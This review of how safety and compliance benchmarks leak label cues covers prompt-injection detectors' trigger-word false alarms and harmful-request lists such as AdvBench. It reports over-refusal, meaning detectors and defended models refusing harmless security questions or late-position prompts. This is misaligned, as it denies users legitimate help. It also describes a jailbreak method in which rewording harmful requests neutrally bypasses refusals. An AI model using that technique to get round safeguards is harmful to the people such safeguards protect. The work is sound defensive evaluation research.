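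In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found several benchmarks in which one part of each example is enough to predict the label. SafePyramid pairs conversations with rules. A word model trained on the rules alone reached an AUROC above 0.90 at every difficulty level, while one trained on the conversations alone scored exactly 0.500. Evidently some rules are labelled "violation" much more often than others. In CompliBench, a field attached to each conversation turn predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.990, because 823 of the 830 violating turns have an altered instruction in that field.

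Removing the field that contains the cue may not solve the problem. Each case in OmniCompliance, a collection covering 20 areas of regulation and company policy, originally ended with the official outcome, such as the size of a fine. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted these outcomes and retrained their probe, its average AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the description contained enough hints.

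A partial-input test can miss a cue that lies in the relation between two parts of the input. For example, if violating cases repeat more words from the rule than compliant ones, a detector could succeed by counting shared words, even though neither part alone predicts the label.

### Looking up repeated material

A lookup takes something that recurs across items, such as a template, a rule or a set of names, and predicts the label that usually appears with it in the training data. Its accuracy can then be compared with that of always guessing the more common class. The lookups of invented names in *AgentDrift* and of tool names in AgentDojo worked this way.

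A related check keeps only test items whose recurring part, such as a rule, does not appear in the training data. In OmniCompliance, 68% of the test cases share a rule with a training case. Sadhu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.956 on all test cases and 0.962 on those with rules not seen in training, so the shared rules had not inflated the probe's overall score. The score for fundamental rights fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 cases remained in that area, too few to rule out chance.

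Lookups take little compute, but the auditor has to know what to look up. They also miss paraphrases. If a model has reworded a template for every item, an exact match will find no repetition.

### Masking or swapping the cue

The checks so far show which word cues a detector could use. To find out whether it uses them, an evaluator has to change the input and run the detector again.

The simplest change is to delete one word. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had picked up a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and wondered whether this was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when they deleted "emergency". A single example shows that one word can decide the result, but not how often this happens.

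Swapping the rule in a compliance benchmark tests the opposite failure, in which a detector ignores something that should matter. Sadhu and colleagues tried this on Latent Policy Guard, a guard model with 4 billion parameters that takes written rules as part of its input. It flagged 182 of 200 cases that each broke a rule. When they replaced the broken rule with one that allowed the same conduct, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of those cases. Its verdict hardly depended on the rule's content, even though it cited the position of the relevant rule correctly 91–95% of the time.

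The test cases came from a set built so that words could not predict the label. In one example, a bank may use simplified checks for dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A second version of the rule swaps the two limits. Two cases describe accounts of $2,500, one personal and one institutional. Under the first rule, using simplified checks is a violation for the personal account but not for the institutional one. Under the second rule, the answers are reversed.

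There are 200 such groups of two rules and two cases. Each rule and each case appears once with each answer in its group, the same principle as in Niven and Kao's negated claims. TF-IDF classifiers trained on the rule, the case or both scored exactly 0.500. The design guarantees this, because adding up word weights cannot capture a label that depends on the combination of rule and case. Latent Policy Guard scored 0.535. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.507 when it had to answer at once, and 0.849 on a sample of 40 groups when it could reason first. The task is therefore solvable, although the test with reasoning was smaller and used far more computation.

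Deleting or swapping text can have side effects. On DynaBench, where the task is to judge whether a conversation violates a policy, Latent Policy Guard had an AUROC of 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated one and 0.913 with none. Sadhu and colleagues think the score was higher without a policy because the input was limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text, typically a word or part of one), and including a policy pushed out useful parts of the conversation. Comparing the correct policy with an unrelated one is more informative, because both take up space in the input.

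### An audit of fourteen benchmarks

In the same audit, Sadhu and colleagues measured the lexical floor of seven compliance benchmarks and, later, seven safety benchmarks. For most of the compliance benchmarks, the word model was a TF-IDF classifier trained on the case, conversation or document without the rule. They trained and tested it by cross-validation within each benchmark.

They compared it with their own probe, which is built from a small set of labelled pairs. The probe subtracts the average activation for violating texts from the average for compliant ones to get a direction, then scores a new text by projecting its activation onto that direction. The probe uses the best of 17 positions in the model, which by itself raises its score. A random direction that also used the best of the 17 positions averaged 0.714 on OmniCompliance, so the probe's 0.952 there should be compared with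 0.714 rather than 0.5.

Sadhu and colleagues call a benchmark "degenerate" if the floor is high and the probe does not clearly exceed it.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Word model | Probe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compliance* | | | | |
| OmniCompliance | enforcement texts | 0.896 | 0.952 | degenerate |
| DynaBench | verdict implied in the text | 0.982 | 0.784 | degenerate |
| SafePyramid | rule text | above 0.90 | 0.871 | degenerate |
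| AIReg-Bench | human experts | 0.957 | 0.943 | degenerate |
| CompliBench | text and metadata | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | moderation labels | 0.802 | 0.832 | clean |
| IFEval | automatic checker | 0.574 | 0.628 | clean |
| *Safety* | | | | |
| ToxicChat | human annotators | 0.903 | 0.884 | degenerate |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | preference labels | 0.895 | 0.903 | degenerate |
| OpenAI Moderation | content categories | 0.850 | 0.893 | clean |
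| Aegis 2.0 | human annotators | 0.836 | 0.809 | clean |
| WildGuard | human annotators | 0.826 | 0.918 | clean |
| Aegis 1.0 | human annotators | 0.811 | 0.752 | clean |
| BeaverTails | human annotators | 0.766 | 0.782 | clean |

Four of the seven compliance benchmarks therefore cannot show whether a probe takes the rule into account, and two of the seven safety benchmarks cannot show whether it uses more than vocabulary. These verdicts are less definite than they look, because they are consistent with a cutoff for the floor somewhere between 0.88 and 0.895, and CompliBench falls just below it even though the word model beat the probe there by a wide margin. A "clean" verdict also doesn't mean that the probe did well, since the word model beat it on both Aegis sets. The SafePyramid figure comes from the rule text, and a model without access to the rule scored 0.500.

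AIReg-Bench shows that careful labelling does not rule out word cues. Experts labelled its 120 documents, but a word model could still separate the compliant documents from the non-compliant ones with an AUROC of 0.957. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to differences in style between the two groups. With so few documents, the margin of error is about 0.04, so there is no clear difference between the word model and the probe.

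TRIDENT, a set of questions about professional conduct in finance, law and medicine, is not among the fourteen but has the highest floor, 0.999. Its two classes differ in form, since one contains requests and the other advice. In a fairer comparison that used only responses, the word model still reached 0.910, compared with 0.802 for the probe.

On OmniCompliance, the probe missed its target, although it appears to beat the word model comfortably. Before the experiments, Sadhu and colleagues had decided that the probe should significantly exceed the best of seven simple baselines in at least 12 of the 20 areas, and it did so in 11. The strongest baseline was usually the sentiment baseline rather than the word model. It uses a direction in the model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews, and its average AUROC was 0.914. An earlier count gave 13 areas because a programming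 error left out this baseline and a rounding error let one area pass. An audit that relies on TF-IDF alone can therefore set the floor too low. But picking the best of seven baselines separately in each area favours whichever scored well there by chance, so the combined floor of 0.925 is probably somewhat too high.

### The DynaBench result

The word model scored 0.982 on DynaBench, with an F1 of 0.88, when it was trained and tested within the 543 conversations of the test set. When Sadhu and colleagues trained the same kind of model on DynaBench's official training set instead, its F1 on the test conversations was between 0.51 and 0.61, below the 0.66 that flagging every conversation would give.

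The words that predict the label in the test set must therefore be largely absent from the training set, or relate to the label differently there. A detector trained on the official data could not have learned this cue, so the cue does not show that any particular detector exploited it, though it still limits what the benchmark can prove.

The right floor depends on the detector's training data. For a detector fitted to part of the test set, like the probe in the audit, the fair comparison is a word model fitted within the test set too. Both could learn the cue, so it is fair to compare the word model's 0.982 with the probe's 0.784, except that the probe was limited to 512 tokens per conversation. For a detector trained on the official data, the fair comparison is a word model trained on the same data, which did no better than a constant answer.

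Latent Policy Guard scored 0.913 on DynaBench without any policy. It had not been fitted to the test conversations, so it presumably detected that something had gone wrong in them. If so, DynaBench would be a poor test of whether a detector applies a policy, even with every word cue removed.

### Probes compared with word counters

In one experiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a TF-IDF baseline and ordinary probes on 500 labelled texts for each of two tasks.

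| Task | Word model | Probe on Qwen 3B | Probe on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.912 |
| Sentiment | 0.710 | 0.958 | 0.975 |

The probe's advantage over the word model is 6 to 8 points on toxicity and about 25 on sentiment. One would expect a smaller gap on toxicity, because insults and threats often contain characteristic words, while the sentiment of a sentence depends more on how its words combine. The small number of labels also favours the probe. A word model has to learn every word from the labelled texts, and 500 texts contain only a fraction of the vocabulary, whereas a probe can use what the language model has already learned about words missing from those texts. With thousands of labels the gap would probably be smaller. On ToxicChat, which has 9,743 prompts, the word model in the compliance audit scored slightly higher than the probe, though that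 was a different kind of probe on a smaller model.

McKenzie and colleagues' study of high-stakes conversations is a stricter test, because the training and test data came from different places. They trained a TF-IDF classifier and their best probe on texts written by GPT-4o, then tested both on six other datasets, including medical reports, posts about mental health and records of AI systems using tools. The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, and the TF-IDF classifier did much worse. Since both were trained on the same texts, the probe must have learned something that generalises better than word frequencies.

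The comparison doesn't establish that the six test sets are free of word cues, because it doesn't include a word model trained on texts from those sets. It also doesn't show that the probe is unaffected by individual words, as the emergency exit example makes clear. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts, so part of what carries over may be specific to how GPT-4o labels high stakes.

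Sadhu and colleagues made a similar comparison across eleven collections, training on ten and testing on the one left out. The word model and the probe had the same average AUROC, 0.728, but their scores on individual collections differed. On OmniCompliance the word model scored 0.523, close to chance, while the probe scored 0.783. The word model did better on the three parts of TRIDENT, with scores from 0.836 to 0.937. When one part was left out, the other two were still in the training data, so the word model could still use any difference in form that the three parts share.

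### What a high floor proves

A high lexical floor shows that a detector can reach that score using vocabulary alone, given training examples from the same benchmark. If a detector scores no higher than the floor, its score is no evidence that it uses anything besides vocabulary. A score slightly above the floor is weak evidence, because a detector with little other ability can reach it by responding to a common phrase.

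Two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes, so a detector that scores the same as a word model does not necessarily rely on the same words. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on OmniCompliance by removing from the probe's scores whatever they could predict from vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy, a measure of how varied a text is. The remainder still had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions given the same treatment. The probe had therefore picked up some information beyond these surface features, even on a benchmark they call degenerate. A simpler check is to report the detector's accuracy on the items that the word model gets wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues did for language inference.

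A word model's high score on ToxicChat may partly reflect legitimate evidence, since abusive words make a message abusive. In a compliance benchmark, however, the label is supposed to depend on the rule, so the benchmark is flawed if a word model succeeds without the rule, even if the words it uses are sensible cues.

A low floor does not rule out cues other than words. IFEval, which checks whether responses follow formatting instructions, has a floor of only 0.574, but a baseline that counts formal features matched or beat the probe in all seven categories.

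## Trigger words in prompt-injection tests

Prompt-injection datasets share wording partly because their builders reuse each other's data. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) takes most of its 15,666 training attacks from 12 public collections. Three of these, including the entries to a prompt-hacking contest called HackAPrompt, supplied 55% of the total. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) builds its attacks from material in the same three collections. A phrase popular with contestants can therefore appear in several benchmarks that look independent.

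Paraphrasing by a language model also makes the test texts more uniform. Shire and Kim had too few examples of two kinds of attack for *PIDS-Bench*, so they used GPT-4o-mini to write three rewordings of each real example. Such template-derived texts make up 24% of their ordinary test set. A word-counting classifier reached an F1 of 0.996 on these texts and 0.947 on the rest.

The benign half of a prompt-injection test usually consists of everyday chatbot requests, which seldom mention system prompts or earlier instructions. On the ordinary test set of *PIDS-Bench*, the word counter had an AUROC of 0.994, while DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same data, had 0.998. Because word counts alone score so high, the test can hardly distinguish a detector that responds to the meaning of an attack from one that responds only to its words. Those words are fairly varied. A hand-written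 list of suspicious patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks, so the word counter must have combined many words rather than relied on one famous phrase.

### How NotInject works

Li and Liu built NotInject to measure how often detectors flag harmless text because of its vocabulary. They first counted words in a set of attacks and a set of benign texts and ranked each list by frequency, with the most frequent word at rank 1. Each word then received the score

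Δr(w) = R_benign(w) − R_attack(w)

A word ranked 3,000th in benign text and 40th in attacks would score 2,960. Ranks are unreliable for rare words, because a word that occurs twice in one set of texts and once in the other can have ranks thousands of places apart, so the highest-scoring words need checking.

In the second step, GPT-4o-mini removed words that it classified as atypical of attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated the remaining words from 1 (rarely found in attacks) to 5 (frequently found), and Li and Liu kept the 113 words with an average rating above 3 as trigger words.

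GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, such as a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning. After a second automatic check and a manual review, each of the three subsets had 113 sentences, for a total of 339. These sentences are hard negatives, so any that a detector flags is a false alarm.

The table shows how eight detectors performed in 2024. "Ordinary text" is the average over the benign parts of two other benchmarks. PINT is a test set from the security company Lakera, which also makes LakeraGuard. BIPIA's attacks are instructions planted in outside material that a model has to read.

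| Detector | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, ordinary text | PINT attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 98.3% | 84.7% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 88.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 92.2% | 66.0% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 86.4% | 68.3% |
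| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 96.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 16.9% | 39.7% |

ProtectAIv2 is the clearest case of a detector that reacts to trigger words, because its false-alarm rate was three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary text. PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops had even higher false-alarm rates on NotInject, but they also flagged about two-thirds or more of the ordinary texts, so trigger words can explain only part of their false alarms.

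Li and Liu compare these results with random guessing, which would be right half the time. That is a poor baseline for NotInject, which contains no attacks, because a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 came close, with almost no false alarms on NotInject, but it missed most of the attacks in other tests.

More trigger words usually meant more false alarms. ProtectAIv2 flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. But the sentences with three trigger words were also more technical. They included 41 technical questions and 19 everyday ones, compared with 16 and 58 among the 113 sentences with one trigger word. Technical language in general may therefore explain some of the increase.

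### Training on hard negatives

Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, to ignore trigger words. After a first round of training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was a sign of bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign sentences around the flagged tokens, then added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

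Increasing the number of added sentences from 500 to 2,000 reduced the share of NotInject that the detector flagged from 25.4% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 71.1%. So a developer who looks only at NotInject would keep adding hard negatives while the detector missed more attacks.

GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test sentences from the same instructions, so InjecGuard may have partly learned what that model's harmless sentences look like. Li and Liu avoided training on NotInject itself, but that does not rule out this kind of overlap.

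Later detectors have done much better on NotInject. *CourtGuard* (2025) reports over 90% accuracy for four detectors built on Llama and Phi models, and 99.09% for the two that use Phi. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives false-alarm rates for several newer guard models:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.00% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
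| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |

Granite, the worst baseline there, went from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. Each subset has only 113 sentences, so one sentence is 0.88% of a subset, and a rise from zero to four sentences could be partly chance.

Low rates like these are useful only if the detector also catches injections, and many of these models are general safety classifiers that were not built to do this. The first version of PromptGuard flagged every NotInject sentence with three trigger words. PromptGuard 2 flagged only 11.5% of them in a later test, but it caught only 36.9% of the attacks in the ordinary test set of *PIDS-Bench*.

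### Effects of words, position and topic

NotInject and ordinary benign text differ in more than their trigger words. Li and colleagues designed a more controlled test for token trigger bias. They make two new versions of a benign prompt. One has a trigger word inserted where the grammar allows it, and the other has a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If refusals rise only for the first version, the trigger word is responsible.

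According to the abstract, Li and colleagues found that inserting a single trigger word increased false refusals by up to 50%. Their main results don't support that description. The nearest figure is for LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary benign texts and 58.5% of the NotInject sentences with three trigger words. This compares two different sets of texts, rather than the same texts with and without one inserted word. Li and colleagues also state that control words had no such effect, but the main results give no rates for them.

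In 2024, Li and Liu found that LakeraGuard flagged only 20.4% of the same 113 sentences. LakeraGuard, a commercial service, may have changed since then. But the 9.1% for ordinary text is identical to the 2024 figure, which suggests that the comparison may combine an old baseline with a new test.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative because they removed the trigger words from the 113 sentences and reran the detectors.

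| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms and most of PromptGuard 2's. The effect is about 11 points for LakeraGuard and negligible for Deepset. Deleting the trigger words can leave an odd sentence, which might itself cause false alarms, so the true effects could be somewhat larger.

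Li and colleagues also tested chat models fine-tuned to resist injections. The two fine-tuning methods, StruQ and SecAlign, teach a model to follow the application's instructions and disregard instructions in the data. Llama 3 without a defence refused 2.2% of the ordinary prompts and 7.1% of the three-word sentences. With SecAlign, it refused none of the ordinary prompts and 15.9% of the three-word sentences. Mistral with SecAlign refused none of the three-word sentences. Trigger words therefore affected these models less, and less consistently, than they affected the separate detectors.

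Position had a much stronger effect. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. For Mistral with SecAlign, the rates were 1.1% and 89.6%. Without a defence, neither model refused more than 4% of the second questions. Li and colleagues explain that injected instructions tend to come late in the training examples, so the models learned to refuse whatever comes last. Refusing the second question is a fault only if both questions were in the part of the prompt reserved for the user's instructions. If the second was in the data part, the defence was working as intended.

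The evidence for a separate topic effect is weak. Li and colleagues argue that the defences do badly on subjects missing from their training data, and report that average accuracy on three academic tests fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ. But they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Five of the six averages in this part of the study also match those from the experiment with two questions per prompt to within a tenth of a point, so they include all the refusals caused by position.

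Accuracy on the first question is a better guide, since position cannot lower it. With StruQ, it fell on MMLU from 68.0% to 60.0% for Llama 3 and from 45.5% to 29.9% for Mistral. So the defences did some general damage, but fine-tuning itself could have caused this, rather than the topics.

These position effects matter for benchmark design. If a builder always appends the attack to the end of a document, its position becomes a cue that counting word frequencies won't reveal.

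### Real questions about security

NotInject's sentences are artificial, each written around a given word. Shire and Kim wanted benign texts that people had actually typed. They collected 872 from three public sets of instructions and conversations, including 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with language models. A topic filter selected texts about subjects such as security, system prompts and prompt design, whether or not a detector had flagged them. Shire and Kim also added 600 texts written for the purpose, in eight groups such as attack analysis, guardrail design and role-play.

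A second annotator checked 200 of the 1,472 texts without seeing the first annotator's labels, and agreed on whether the text was benign in 199 cases. Labelling errors can therefore explain very little of what follows.

The seven detectors are three that Shire and Kim trained on their own data (the first three in the table), two off-the-shelf injection detectors, and two general safety classifiers.

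| Detector | F1, ordinary test | False alarms, 872 collected texts | False alarms, 600 written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

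DeBERTa-v3 had the best F1 and flagged only 1.2% of the benign texts in the ordinary test, but it flagged nearly a third of the collected ones. Raising its threshold would not help much, because almost a third of all the hard benign texts scored at least 0.9. No threshold gave any of the three trained detectors an F1 of 0.95 with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the collected texts. Comparisons between groups are less reliable because only the first group was trained on data from this benchmark.

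The word counter is the one detector whose reasons are open to inspection. Its highest weights belong to common words such as "and", "the" and "you", which probably reflect differences in style between the two classes. Next come words about systems and instructions:

| Word | Weight towards "attack" |
|---|---|
| tool | 5.88 |
| internal | 5.83 |
| disregard | 5.18 |
| system | 5.11 |
| guidelines | 5.03 |
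| instructions | 4.53 |
| hidden | 4.06 |

Words about overriding instructions appear in 22.7% of the 872 collected texts, and words about systems, tools or context in 39.2%. One user asked for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking, and the word counter gave the request an 85% probability of being an attack.

Shire and Kim say this evidence applies only to the word counter. DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 make similar mistakes, often with high confidence, so they may well use similar cues, but no one has examined their internals to confirm it.

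Single words probably don't fully explain which texts DeBERTa-v3 flags. Shire and Kim marked the collected texts that contain explicit instruction patterns, such as asking the model to play a role or run a script. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of these and 24.7% of the others. The difference remained among texts from a single source, so where the texts came from doesn't fully explain it.

They also tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 hard negatives to the training data. DeBERTa-v3's false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 written texts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected texts. DistilBERT's rate on the collected texts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but the change was not statistically significant across five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 hard negatives instead made no consistent difference.

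The most likely explanation is that the detectors learned to recognise the written texts as a genre. If so, a good score on hard negatives means little when the training examples came from the same author or followed the same guidelines. Shire and Kim did not test whether hard negatives drawn from real conversations would work better.

### Different applications and settings

A detector's error rate also depends on the application it protects. Kholkar and Ahuja tested detectors in six settings, including travel booking, film questions and Python programming. Each attack starts with a plausible request for that application and ends with a malicious one, and GPT-4o reworded the text linking the two to avoid common trigger words. The benign prompts have the same structure but end harmlessly, and their linking text contains trigger words from NotInject. This reverses the usual relation between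 trigger words and attacks.

ProtectAIv2 flagged 27% of the benign prompts about Python and 82% of those about travel, while Deepset flagged all of the Python prompts and only 17% of the travel ones. A company choosing between the two by average score could easily pick the worse one for its product. GPT-4o's false-alarm rates varied less, from 3% to 13%, though it had also written the test.

Two of the other results are hard to believe. Fmops flagged no prompts at all, whereas Li and Liu had found that it flagged nearly everything. InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks in five of the six settings and flagged at least 98% of the benign prompts. A detector that only searched for trigger words would produce this pattern, since the benign prompts contain them and the attacks mostly do not, but InjecGuard had flagged only 12.7% of NotInject, which uses the same words. Swapped labels would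 also produce this pattern, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own detector, CaptureGuard, on data made the same way. In three test settings, it missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of benign prompts. It did worse than InjecGuard on outside benchmarks, raising false alarms on 21.0% of NotInject and catching only 54.8% of BIPIA attacks. As with the 419 hard negatives, most of the benefit was limited to test data that resembled the training data.

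*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared word-based models, fine-tuned language models and combinations of the two under several conditions. The language models did best on test data similar to the training data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a simple word-based model was still competitive on a benchmark with hard negatives. This is surprising because hard negatives are meant to defeat word matching. Either the language models had relied on similar cues, or the hard negatives contained other words that distinguished them from attacks.

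Akinrele and Gowda also distinguish between ranking texts correctly and making usable decisions. When nearly all traffic is harmless, a detector needs a very low false-positive rate, and at that rate even one with a good AUROC may catch few attacks. They found that explicit checks for structures such as fake system messages helped somewhat at low false-positive rates in the harder conditions.

### Attacks without trigger words

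Hard negatives fix one defect of the usual test. If a builder adds enough of them to make a phrase as common in benign texts as in attacks, a detector that looks only for that phrase has an AUROC of 0.5.

Hard negatives cannot change the true-positive rate, because it depends only on the attacks. They therefore do not show whether a detector misses most attacks that lack the trigger phrase. Such a detector can still have a high true-positive rate if few attacks lack the phrase.

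Some evidence suggests that the weakness is real. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that when the developers of prompt-shield, a detection tool, tested it on three outside collections of attacks, pattern matching caught only about 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. This is only one tool, but its developers had little reason to understate its performance. ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard caught around 90% or more of the attacks in PINT but about a tenth of those in BIPIA. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so missing trigger words may be only part of the reason.

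A benchmark therefore needs attacks with and without trigger words, as well as benign texts with and without them. Leaving out any of the four groups creates a new shortcut. In the test by Kholkar and Ahuja, for example, a detector could do well by treating trigger words as a sign that a text is benign. Even with all four groups, the attacks and benign texts may differ in topic, length or style, unless each attack is paired with a benign text that matches it in these respects.

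## Overt wording in harmful-request tests

In a harmful-request test, the detector is usually the chat model itself. An evaluator sends it requests it should refuse, then reports either the share it refuses or the share that produce a harmful answer, called the attack success rate.

AdvBench and HarmBench are the best-known lists of such requests. AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has 520 short instructions on topics such as malware, fraud and weapons. A study of attacks needs requests that models normally refuse, so that it can test whether the attack changes the response. Many researchers have since reused the list as a safety test in its own right. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), safety-trained models refused nearly all of the unmodified requests even in the original study.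 Researchers also use the list to test separate guard models, as in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025).

HarmBench's standard set has 200 requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used 159 of them, in six categories that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment.

Both lists contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Openly incriminating wording makes the test even easier. Someone who asks for help to "commit identity theft" has told the model that the request is criminal, so the model can refuse correctly without working out what anyone could do with the answer. If nearly every request contains such a phrase, the refusal rate is very little evidence of how the model handles requests without one.

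### Triggering cues

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed function words and common instruction verbs such as "write" and "create" from the two lists, then made word clouds of the 40 most frequent single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences. The common words included "steal" and "hack", and the longer sequences included "steal sensitive information", "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught".

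They call these expressions triggering cues and divide them into two kinds. Inherent cues, such as "commit suicide", have a negative or sensitive meaning on their own. Contextual cues take on such a meaning when they appear in a harmful request. For example, the words in "without getting caught" are harmless, but after a request for help with a crime, the phrase shows that the writer wants to avoid detection.

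Eisenstein's test separates the cues that are reasonable evidence from those that are spurious. Replacing "steal" with "buy" often makes a request harmless, so a model should treat "steal" as evidence of harm. The phrase "without getting caught" is spurious, because deleting it from a request for help with identity theft leaves the request just as harmful, and adding it to a question about planning a surprise party leaves the question harmless.

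The word clouds show which phrases are common, but not what share of the requests contain them or how often they occur in benign requests. Without both figures, no one can calculate how much the cues could raise a score. Golchin and Wetter also argue that real attackers rarely write so openly. That is plausible for skilled attackers but less obvious for people acting on impulse, and the word analysis doesn't compare the test requests with real harmful ones.

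### Near-copies and independent tests

Golchin and Wetter also measured how similar the requests are to each other. They converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair within a dataset. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold.

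At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to another request, and at 0.99, over 11% still were. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its requests were duplicated, compared with 3.5% of a GSM8K sample of the same size.

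The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. AdvBench requests are short and often begin with the same words, which raises their similarity even when their subjects differ. Maths problems vary more in their names, objects and numbers. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce this effect, and differences in format can't explain the requests that are almost exact copies.

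The repetition probably comes from how AdvBench's creators built the dataset. They wrote 50 requests by hand, then repeatedly showed a language model five of them and asked for ten more. The dataset's appendix contradicts *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, which describes the list as hand-curated. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found similar repetition when they had one model write thousands of texts from a few examples.

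Near-copies reduce the number of independent tests. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, 207 of the 520 remained. If a model always treats near-copies alike, the full list provides at most 207 independent tests. For a model that refuses 90% of the requests, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points with 520 independent tests and 4.1 points with 207. The true margin depends on how consistently the model treats the copies, and a formula for effective sample size accounts for this.

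Near-copies can also change the score. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 100 requests are versions of the same one, and a model refuses all of these but only half of the other 50. Its refusal rate is 75%, although it refuses only 26 of the 51 distinct requests, or 51%.

Many papers use only part of a prompt list, which makes the estimates less precise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, cite evaluations with as few as 40 or 50 prompts. They calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That calculation assumes independent prompts, so near-duplicate prompts would widen the interval.

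Combining several benchmarks does not solve the problem. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks and removed those that appeared in more than one, leaving 1,946. This check would not remove the near-copies within AdvBench. The benchmarks also share material. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced 313 prompts to correct faults in earlier lists, but about 10% of these prompts come from AdvBench.

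### Neutral wording

When Golchin and Wetter reworded the requests in neutral language but kept their harmful intent, the ten models tested refused far less often. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate was 3.86% before the rewording and 87.54% after it. On HarmBench, it was 10.55% before and 79.10% after. They conclude that the models had mostly been reacting to triggering cues rather than to harmful intent.

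The original AdvBench requests were easy to refuse. Seven of the ten models gave a harmful answer to five or fewer of the 207 requests, so the list could hardly distinguish between them.

The alarming words may not explain the whole change. The rewording affected more than individual words, and it may have made some requests less harmful or less realistic. A model could then have answered because of those differences rather than because a familiar word was missing. Golchin and Wetter compared the original requests only with the reworded ones. A useful control would have kept the alarming words but made the other changes.

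The scoring is another weakness. GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the answers, and it judged the two versions under different instructions. For a reworded request, it received a description of the original harmful aim and rated how unsafe and how usable the answer was. For an original request, it rated only safety. Golchin and Wetter compared the judge's ratings with people's ratings, but this doesn't remove the difference in instructions. Still, judging errors alone are unlikely to account for a rise of 84 points.

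Both authors work for Labelbox, a data company that could benefit if developers replaced their existing benchmarks. An independent replication would therefore be useful, but no direct one seems to have appeared.

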